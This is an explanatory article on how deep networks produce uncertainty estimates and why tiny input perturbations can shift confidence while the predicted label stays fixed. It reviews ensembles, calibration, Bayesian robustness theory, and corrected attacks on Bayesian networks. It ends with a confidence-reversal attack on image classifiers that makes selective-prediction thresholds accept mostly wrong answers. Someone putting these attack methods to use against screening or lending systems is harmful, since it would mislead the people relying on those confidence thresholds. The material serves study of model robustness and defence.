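# Why small input changes can shift a deep model's uncertainty, and what an explanation of uncertainty would need to show

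## What an uncertainty estimate is and how a network produces one

An uncertainty estimate is a number that a machine-learning model produces to indicate how uncertain one of its predictions is. High confidence means low uncertainty. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind image recognition and large language models, can output such a number with each label or answer, and people and software use it to decide which answers to accept. A small change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change the number substantially while the answer stays the same. This raises doubts about what the number responds to and what identifying its causes would explain.

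In breast cancer screening, an uncertainty estimate can determine whether a radiologist reads an exam. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a test of this approach by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center. An AI model reads every exam and outputs a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty estimate. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the model's verdict stands; otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The team used half of 41,469 past exams to set the thresholds and the other half to evaluate the approach. Uncertainty was below the threshold for 38% of exams. The approach detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and almost the same number of women were recalled for tests.

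The model gave a low malignancy score to the exam of a 52-year-old woman who had cancer. Its uncertainty was 0.57, which counted as certain, so the exam would not have been referred to a radiologist. The model was also wrong about two other women with cancer, but its uncertainty was 0.86 and 0.98, so their exams would have been referred. If a change to the image had lowered the 0.86 to 0.57 without changing the model's classification, that exam would not have been referred either.

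Accepting only the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold, and referring the rest, goes by the name of selective prediction.

### From class scores to one number

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the softmax confidence.

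Predictive entropy uses the whole set of probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the classes c.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In the example it is 1.20 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three classes. Two predictions can have the same softmax confidence but different entropies. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same top value as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first set and 1.37 bits for the second. A readout is a rule that computes a confidence or uncertainty score from a model's outputs or internal activations, and much of what follows depends on the choice of readout.

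Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued against treating a classifier's softmax output as the model's confidence. They sketched a classifier trained on data from a single interval. Outside that interval, the fitted function continues in the same direction, so a point far from all the data gets a large logit and a probability of 1, even though the training data provides no evidence about that point.

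A language model's answer is a string of words, and many strings mean the same thing, which complicates estimating its uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe several ways to estimate uncertainty in these models. One uses the probability the model assigned to the words it produced. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Another method is to prompt the model to state its confidence, which takes little compute but is fragile. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct.

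### Two kinds of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Tossing a coin involves both kinds of uncertainty. As Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, more tosses give a better estimate of the coin's bias, but no number of tosses lets anyone predict how it will land next.

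The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the features and the model. Sokol and colleagues note that measuring an extra feature can separate cases that used to overlap, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty but often raises epistemic uncertainty, because the larger problem needs more data. A linear classifier can assign low uncertainty to a point in a region with no training data, while a more flexible classifier trained on the same data does not.

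Predictive entropy does not distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the network has learned. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy even if the network has nothing left to learn about digits, and an image unlike anything in the training set may have high entropy too. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires more than one prediction for the same input.

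### Turning disagreement into a number

An ensemble provides several predictions for the same input. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged their class probabilities. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg report that such ensembles have generally outperformed the alternatives in independent benchmarks, though the gap narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated (a term explained below). The drawback is that five networks require five times as much training and memory as one.

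Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani left it on at prediction time, so passing the same input through the network many times gives slightly different outputs. Their average is the prediction and their spread is the uncertainty. The method needs no retraining if the network already had dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification of Central Canal Stenosis Deep Learning Classifier*, a study of spinal scans, used 25 passes per scan and flagged cases with high variance for a radiologist to review. But the randomly thinned networks are all similar to one another, and according to Gillis and Trappenberg the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

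With several predictions in hand, the total entropy splits into two parts. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived the split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* for Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights in place of one fixed set. For an ensemble it reads:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information.

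The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, or expected entropy, represents aleatoric uncertainty, which remains within each network's prediction. Mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the network's weights from seeing the true label, and it is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

Suppose two networks each give a probability that a scan shows a tumour.

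| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Scan B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The two scans have the same average prediction and total entropy. On scan A, both networks' predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. On scan B, each network makes a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions contradict each other, so more training data might resolve the disagreement. Researchers dispute whether the two terms isolate the two kinds of doubt, but the split can be useful in practice. In a toy problem where the noise varied along the input, Depeweg and colleagues found that mutual information was highest where training data were scarce, while total entropy did not identify those regions.

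Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, pointed out that mutual information can never exceed total uncertainty, because expected entropy cannot be negative. Anything that pushes the average prediction close to certainty therefore forces both mutual information and expected entropy down, regardless of how much the model has actually learned about such inputs. They also showed that the variance of the predicted probabilities, a cruder measure that many papers use, approximates mutual information up to a constant factor.

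### Calibration and ranking

Researchers usually have no true uncertainty value to compare an estimate with, so they judge many estimates together against the model's errors.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, and makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins; *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, uses 15 of equal width. A common way to improve calibration is temperature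 scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. This changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

Ranking quality depends only on whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, so a threshold would tend to keep the wrong answers and refer the right ones.

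The risk-coverage curve describes the same ability in terms closer to screening practice. Coverage is the fraction of predictions that the threshold accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. Moving the threshold traces the curve, and the area under it summarises performance across all thresholds. A lower area is better. Take five predictions, one of them wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the risk is zero until the last prediction is accepted, and the area, computed as the average risk over the five steps, is 0.04. If it has the highest confidence, it is accepted first and the area is 0.46. Accuracy is 80% in both cases. Unlike AUROC, the area also depends on how many errors the model makes in total. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) cautions that two scores with equal AUROC can differ in how many errors have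 the very highest confidence, where no threshold is likely to catch them.

Calibration and ranking are separate properties, and a model can have either without the other. The malware paper gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every prediction. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. Conversely, squaring every confidence value can ruin the calibration but leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports a real but less extreme case. Its network had a worse ECE (0.076) than all four of the simpler models it was compared with, yet 60% of its mistakes were in the most uncertain third of cases, and accuracy rose above 95% when the network answered only the 70% of cases with the lowest uncertainty.

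A system with a fixed threshold needs uncertainty estimates that rank cases well and stay on the same scale. If every estimate in the mammography study dropped by the same amount, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve would not change, but some exams that used to go to radiologists would no longer reach them.

### How small a change, and who makes it

For images, researchers usually define a "small" change by a perturbation budget, a cap on how far each pixel value may move. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8, about 3% of the range. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where the left side is the largest absolute difference between the new image x′ and the old image x, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so the whole image may shift slightly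 at once.

Some experiments also require that the predicted label or answer stay the same. Such a prediction-preserving perturbation changes the uncertainty estimate but nothing else that a user would see. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, enforced this strictly for models that answer questions about pictures. They saved each altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image, ran the model again, and discarded the picture if the answer differed by even one token (a word or piece of a word).

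Trying random noise within the budget is not a very efficient way to find such changes. An attacker with full access to the model, including its parameters, can do much better. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) is one of many papers that consider this "white-box" setting. The attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise or lower the uncertainty estimate, and then adjust all pixels accordingly, in one step or many. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has to find a good direction by trial and error. An attacker who can't even query the model can still build the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers.

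These settings are useful for different practical questions. A full-access attack shows the worst that can happen within the budget, whether or not anyone would carry it out. A hospital whose model is behind a locked interface may care more about the query-only result, or about the effect of ordinary scanner noise.

### Explaining uncertainty is not measuring the uncertainty of an explanation

*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers, distinguishes two lines of research with confusingly similar names. One explains a model's confidence in its predictions, and the other assesses how reliable an explanation is.

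Suppose a model labels a scan as cancer with high entropy. An explanation of that uncertainty would identify which regions of the scan, or which gaps in the training data, made the model unsure. One could also compute 25 heat maps of the regions that led to the label "cancer", with dropout switched on, and measure how much they vary. That would not explain the model's uncertainty, because the heat maps could be stable for a very uncertain prediction or vary a good deal for a confident one.

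Explaining a model's uncertainty and measuring the uncertainty in an explanation sometimes involve the same mathematics. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that explains each ensemble member's prediction separately, then takes the variance of those explanations for each feature as the explanation of the uncertainty. As the paper acknowledges, most people would read that variance as uncertainty in the explanation. The two coincide only under certain conditions, including that the explanation scales linearly with the prediction, and several popular explanation methods do not meet these conditions.

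## Why a small input change can move uncertainty while the prediction stays the same

### Room to move inside a decision region

A classifier predicts the label with the largest logit, and its confidence depends on how far that logit is ahead of the others. The inputs that share a label form a decision region, separated from neighbouring regions by the decision boundary. Within a region, the logits can vary a good deal, changing the confidence but not the label.

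With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), where the logit margin γ is the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one. If a small input change reduces the margin from 3 to 1 without crossing the decision boundary, the confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.731 but the label stays the same. At the boundary, the margin is 0 and the confidence is 0.5. With more than two classes, the entropy can change even when the top probability stays the same.

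Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved how far the logits have to move before a label can change. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits and ‖Δ‖₂ its length (the square root of the sum of squares). A label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖₂.

The √2 appears because the shortest logit change that closes the gap lowers the top logit and raises a rival by the same amount. The result holds for every classifier and every kind of input change. Suppose the margin is 3 and the logits move by a distance of 2. The margin can shrink by at most √2 × 2, or about 2.83, so the predicted label cannot change. But in a two-class model the margin can still fall to 0.17, which lowers the confidence from 0.953 to 0.54. So even when the label is guaranteed to stay the same, the confidence can still take almost any value in its range.

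Kalita and Singh measure changes in the label and changes in confidence separately. Label stability is the fraction of mild input changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, that keep the label. Confidence deviation is the average change in the top probability. Either can change without the other. For example, if a second class becomes the top prediction with exactly the confidence the first one had, the label has changed but the deviation is zero.

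Confidence can fall only so far before the label flips, but it can keep rising without changing the label. An input with a margin of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.62, and adding 2 to the margin raises that to 0.92. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked image classifiers by pushing correct predictions towards the decision boundary and wrong ones away from it. They point out that this takes a smaller change than an ordinary attack, which has to move the input across the boundary. When the margin is very large, a shift of 2 has little effect on confidence. Reducing the margin from 10 to 8 lowers confidence from 0.99995 to 0.9997, though this can still change how the prediction ranks against others.

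### Many tiny changes add up

It remains to explain how a change too small to see can move a logit by 2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs nothing more than a linear model with many inputs. (An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a model fail.)

Take a two-class linear model whose margin is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, say the pixels of a 100 × 100 image. Each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Changing one pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the margin by only 0.0002. But if every pixel moves in the direction that lowers the margin, up where the weight is negative and down where it is positive, all 10,000 effects point the same way:

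10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel. The sum of 10,000 random steps of ±0.0002 has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the aligned shift. The table gives entropy in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| | Margin | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 0.953 | 0.19 | A |
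| Each pixel changed by 0.01, signs aligned against the weights | 1 | 0.731 | 0.58 | A |
| Each pixel changed by 0.01, signs random (typical range) | 2.98 to 3.02 | 0.952 to 0.953 | 0.19 | A |

In general, the aligned shift is the change per input times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The random shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. A higher-resolution image has more pixels, so an attacker can produce a larger aligned shift without changing any pixel more than before.

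Tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence of stability, and an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports this. They trained a network on handwritten digits after randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 0.25. They then altered test digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifted every pixel by the same 0.25, but in whichever direction increased the model's error. The network misclassified 86.2% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.3%. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%, so training on noise had helped very little.

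To flip a label, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest (worst-case) change that flips it, where d is the number of input values. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this in *Robustness of classifiers* for linear classifiers and for any classifier whose decision boundary is smooth and bends little. For the ImageNet photographs they used, √d is about 400. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for two common models of random noise.

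Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search for the worst change only within m randomly chosen directions. The required length is then √(d/m) × r, so an attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be invisible in a photograph. They tested this on image networks of several sizes, with 1,000 images for each, and the average length was within 10% of the formula's value in every case. They inferred from this close fit and from two-dimensional plots of the boundaries that real decision boundaries are nearly flat. They did not measure the curvature, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

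All of these theorems are about labels. In a two-class linear model they also apply to confidence, because the inputs with a confidence of exactly 0.9 form a flat surface parallel to the decision boundary, and the same argument works for crossing either one. For deep networks, the argument would hold only if surfaces of equal confidence were also nearly flat. That is plausible, but Fawzi and colleagues examined only the decision boundaries.

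A natural test for language models is to paraphrase the question many times and average the change in the output. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines sensitivity this way, as the average divergence between the model's output distributions before and after a random perturbation. The paper notes that this average is a lower bound on the worst case, and equals it only when the random perturbations concentrate on the worst one. In the linear example, the bound would be very loose, because the typical shift was 0.02 and the worst was 2.

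### How far the linear account fits deep networks

Many deep networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network of these units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear function in each. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that such networks are linear enough for many small input changes to add up to a large change in the output, and they took the success of their one-step attack as evidence.

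Later evidence is mixed. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) restricted attacks to subspaces of different sizes. The success rate depended on the budget and the share of available dimensions in the way a toy linear model predicts. When the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the formula contains the same √(m/d) as the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues.

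However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its attacked version lie in the same linear region, and found that they did not. The straight line between them crossed many regions, significantly more than a line in a random direction did. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that some linear classifiers don't suffer from adversarial examples, although its controlled experiments support linearity as one cause.

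The strict version of the linear account, with a single linear piece around each input, is therefore false. But the adding-up argument only requires the slopes in successive pieces to be similar enough for their effects to accumulate, and the number of pieces does not measure how much the slope changes from one to the next. The close agreement with the √(d/m) rule suggests that the slopes are often similar enough, but nobody has proved this for trained networks in general.

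### Disagreement can move while the average stands still

So far the uncertainty estimate has come from one network's logits. An ensemble's estimate also depends on how much its members disagree, and that disagreement can change even when their average prediction stays the same.

Take two linear members with two inputs each. The first has weights (1, 1) and the second has weights (1, −1).

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Variance |
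|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The mean depends only on the first input, and the variance is the square of the second. Changing the second input can therefore set the disagreement to any value without changing the mean. Going from the second row to the first is the more worrying direction, because it makes two members that disagreed look unanimous. The label is the same in both rows. If the outputs are logits, the average probability falls slightly, from 0.881 in the first row to 0.871 in the second, because the softmax function is curved.

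More generally, keeping the mean output of a linear ensemble fixed rules out only one direction of input change. With 10,000 inputs, 9,999 directions remain. Most of these leave every member's output unchanged, but if the ensemble has five members with independent weights, four of them change how the members differ. Keeping the mean fixed for each of several classes rules out one direction per class, which is still few compared with the number of pixels. A change can also move the mean and still preserve the prediction, as long as the same class stays on top.

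Small changes to many inputs can also add up to a large disagreement between ensemble members. Suppose two linear members again take 10,000 inputs, and their average weights have size 0.02. For each input, one member's weight is 0.01 above the average and the other's is 0.01 below it, but which member is higher varies from input to input. Changing each input by 0.01, with signs that match the first member's deviations from the average, raises that member's output by about 1 and lowers the other's by about 1. If the signs of the deviations are unrelated to the signs of the average weights, the mean prediction moves by only about 0.02. Two members that agreed exactly before the change now differ by 2. The same reasoning applies to small steps in a deep network, which is close to linear only locally.

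### The theory that Bayesian averaging cancels the weakness

In the two-member example, the slopes along the second input are 1 and −1, so they cancel in the average. One line of theory holds that such cancellation happens systematically when Bayesian neural networks average over their weights. The idea that these networks might cope better with adversarial attacks is older than the theory. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) found in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* that the networks became less accurate under attack but also more uncertain.

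*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) set out the theoretical argument, part of it as a conjecture that Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues later proved in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Real images occupy only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. If a network fits the data perfectly everywhere on that slice, its error is zero there and has no slope along it. Any slope that an attacker could exploit must therefore be at right angles to the slice, and the training data do not constrain slopes in those directions. For any infinitely wide network that fits the data, another fits equally well and has exactly the opposite slope off the slice. For example, if all the data lie on the line where the second input is zero, the two members above fit the data identically and have opposite slopes away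 from that line.

Opposites cancel only if they carry equal weight in the average. The proof that they do cancel uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, a well-understood probability distribution over functions. The process's average prediction is a weighted sum of similarity scores between the new input x and each training input x′. When the similarity depends on the dot product x·x′, its slope in a direction v is proportional to v·x′. If all training inputs lie in a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, then v·x′ is zero for every x′, so the average prediction has no slope in the direction v.

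The theorem requires infinite width, an average over the true posterior (the exact distribution over weights given the data), and data on a flat subspace. Real networks are finite, researchers can usually only approximate the posterior, and nobody expects natural images to lie on a flat subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that the result should hold approximately for curved data, because distant training points have little influence on a prediction, but do not prove it. They also warn that a vanishing slope may not stop the fast gradient sign method in a finite network. The method uses only the sign of the slope, so a tiny slope with the right sign works as well as a large one.

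Even where the theorem applies exactly, it covers only the average prediction. Bortolussi and colleagues state that the slopes of the individual networks still vary, and they measured this variation in a two-dimensional toy problem. So as an input moves off the data, the average can stay the same while the spread around it changes, as in the two-member example. If the spread grows, the uncertainty estimate is arguably behaving as it should, but the theorem doesn't rule out a change chosen to shrink the spread again.

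Bortolussi and colleagues ran experiments that seemed to support the theory. They trained Bayesian networks on handwritten digits with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that many researchers treat as the gold standard for such networks. In one test, a multi-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.1 failed on 86% of digits against a Bayesian network, compared with 33% against an ordinary network.

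In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the public code behind several such results and found errors that had weakened the attacks. An attack on an averaged prediction should use the slope of that prediction's error, but the code averaged the slopes of the separate networks' errors, which usually gives a weaker attack. The code also applied the softmax function twice. Very large logits caused numerical overflow, so for many images the computed slope was exactly zero and the attack had no direction to follow. These zero slopes came from the arithmetic, not from the cancellation in the theorem. After the corrections, the accuracy of a network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on attacked digits fell from the reported 97% to 2.19%.

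Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods on three image datasets. Multi-step attacks reduced accuracy to single digits in every case, with no significant difference from ordinary networks, and attacks on the uncertainty estimates also worked. They argue that the theorem, which they don't dispute, doesn't describe the networks people can actually train, and on the evidence they are right.

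*Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a narrower theoretical result about what these networks learn. It studies mean-field networks, a common approximation that treats each weight as an independent Gaussian variable, and measures the complexity of a learned pattern by the number of input parts that must all be present for it to affect the output. It proves that patterns with many parts are more sensitive to random perturbation and so harder to learn when the features are noisy. Strictly, the proof applies to an ordinary network with noise added to its inputs and early layers, which closely matched the Bayesian network in the paper's experiments. The proof considers only random noise, and given the √d gap, it would not rule out many worst-case changes.

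More recent work does not rely on Bayesian models being robust by default. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds the attack into the calculation of the posterior, and the resulting model is consistently more robust to perturbation than one with the classical posterior. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) does something similar for larger models. The improvement in the first paper shows that the classical posterior does not give all the protection available.

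### Weaknesses that ensemble members share

The weaknesses of an ensemble's members cancel out only if they differ, and often they are similar. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial examples, and that averaging several models does not reduce the vulnerability much. Galil and El-Yaniv relied on this similarity when they computed input changes on ten networks and used them against others.

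In the linear model, each member's weights are the sum of a part that all members share and a part of its own. Averaging five members shrinks the individual parts by a factor of about √5, provided they are unrelated, but leaves the shared part unchanged. If the shared weights have size 0.02, the aligned change from the first table lowers every member's margin by 2. The average margin drops from 3 to 1, but the variance of the margins stays the same, so the disagreement between members does not reveal the change.

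*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) notes more generally that the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake, or all be confident about the same unfamiliar input. This follows from the definition of an ensemble. Experiments have shown that weaknesses carry over from one network to another, but the reason is less certain. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to the near-linearity of the models, an explanation open to the same doubts as the linear account.

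### Features that lose track of distance

Most of a deep network is a feature extractor, a stack of layers that converts the input into a shorter list of numbers called features. The last layer computes the logits from these features alone. Any distortion the extractor introduces carries over to uncertainty estimates computed from the features. Two kinds of distortion matter.

If the extractor stretches distances, a small change in the input causes a large change in the features, and the uncertainty can jump. If it compresses them, inputs that are far apart end up with nearly the same features, and an image unlike anything in the training data can get the low uncertainty of a familiar one. Researchers call the second problem feature collapse. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes both as violations of a two-sided limit,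 the bi-Lipschitz condition:

K₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K₂ × d(x, x′),

where f is the feature extractor, d is a distance, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse and the upper limit prevents stretching. A network can violate both at once, compressing most directions and stretching a few.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explained why one type of training causes collapse. They studied models that place a Gaussian process on top of learned features. The training objective has a term for fitting the data and a penalty for complexity. Once the model fits the data, the first term settles at a constant, and the only way left to improve the objective is to reduce the penalty. The penalty falls when the features of different inputs line up with one another, so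 training pushes them together. The authors prove this for their type of model. The proof does not cover ordinary softmax classifiers.

They also measured the effect by training models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and testing whether uncertainty was higher for photographs of house numbers, which the models had never seen. AUROC is the chance that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. For one model, it was 0.498 without the bi-Lipschitz constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. For another, it rose from 0.876 to 0.958. Accuracy without the constraint was above 93%, so it did not reveal the problem. The constrained and unconstrained models also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

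Stretching is also easy to find in trained networks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that some batch normalisation layers, a standard type of layer that rescales the features, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 after training, and that 95% of the individual channels had a factor above 1. Factors in successive layers can multiply, but the product is only an upper limit on the stretching for a particular input.

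*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that methods based on distance or density in feature space had not matched deep ensembles, and conjectures that feature collapse may be a reason.

### High confidence far from the data

The classifier that Gal and Ghahramani sketched became fully confident far from its training data. A ReLU network behaves this way because it is piecewise linear. It has finitely many linear regions, so an input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters one it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the two leading logits change at the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, it adds 5 over 10 units, which is enough on its own for a confidence of 0.993.

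van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. An ordinary softmax network was certain everywhere except in a narrow strip along the decision boundary. The narrowness of the strip matters for small changes too. In the 10,000-pixel model, confidence is below 0.9 only where the margin is below 2.2, and a change of 0.011 per pixel is enough to go from the boundary to a margin of 2.2. An input that the model treats as a toss-up is then a barely visible step away from one that it treats as nearly settled.

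An ensemble does not always reveal that an input is far from the training data. The members' logits usually diverge there, but the softmax function can hide the difference. If two members favor the same class by logit margins of 10 and 20, both give it a probability above 0.9999, and the mutual information is close to zero.

Some methods aim to make uncertainty grow with distance from the data, but the details of the approximation can prevent this. In another toy problem, van Amersfoort and colleagues left a gap in the training data and compared two approximations to a Gaussian process. One, based on a fixed set of random features, gave high uncertainty in the gap after training on 1,000 points. After training on a million points from the same distribution, which still left the gap empty, its uncertainty there was as low as in regions with data.

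## The case that confidence can be manipulated on its own: image and graph classifiers

Suppose someone alters a classifier's inputs so that every predicted label stays the same, but the wrong predictions now come with more confidence than the correct ones. Companies usually monitor accuracy, so they would not notice the change, yet anyone who accepts only the most confident predictions would get mostly errors. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who raised the model's confidence in applicants who will default could push the lender towards bankruptcy without changing the model's accuracy.

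### Reversing the order of predictions

In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv published an attack that pushes correct predictions towards the decision boundary and wrong ones away from it, without changing any predicted label. If a change to an image flipped the label, they shrank the change, and if that failed, they left the image as it was. In one of their examples, a network labelled both a tank and a pair of binoculars as tanks. The network was initially more confident about the real tank, but the attack made it more confident about the binoculars.

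Galil and El-Yaniv ran their main experiments on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The attacker could see only the target network's labels, and computed the changes on ten other networks, all with the ResNet50 architecture. When the target was also a ResNet50, changing each pixel value by at most 0.005 (slightly more than one step on the 0-to-255 scale) raised the area under the risk-coverage curve from 69.9 to 436.9, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. They multiply these areas by 1,000, so the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, rose from about 7% to 44%.

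If the confidence values were random, the error rate among accepted predictions would be 24% at every threshold, the same as the overall rate, and the area would be about 240. If every wrong prediction had higher confidence than every correct one, the area would be about 582. After the attack, a user would therefore have done better picking predictions at random than picking those with the highest confidence.

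| Target | No attack | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 282 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, 30 passes | 94.5 | 212.6 | 275.2 | 282 |
| Five ResNet50s, changes computed on ResNet50s | 63.8 | 279.1 | 381.0 | 224 |
| Five ResNet50s, changes computed on other architectures | 63.8 | 182.1 | 290.8 | 224 |

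The last column is the overall error rate on the same scale. The headline result is the most favourable case for the attacker, because the target had the same architecture as the ten networks used to compute the changes. For the other single networks, a budget of 0.005 made the confidence estimates much worse, though still somewhat better than random. At 0.05, they were worse than random for all five architectures tested.

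Even a budget of 0.0005 doubled the area for ResNet50, to 141.9. That budget is about an eighth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round the change away. The result matters only if the attacker can directly alter the numbers fed to the network.

An attacker with full access did more harm. With a budget of 0.005, almost all of an EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Standard adversarial training gave no significant protection.

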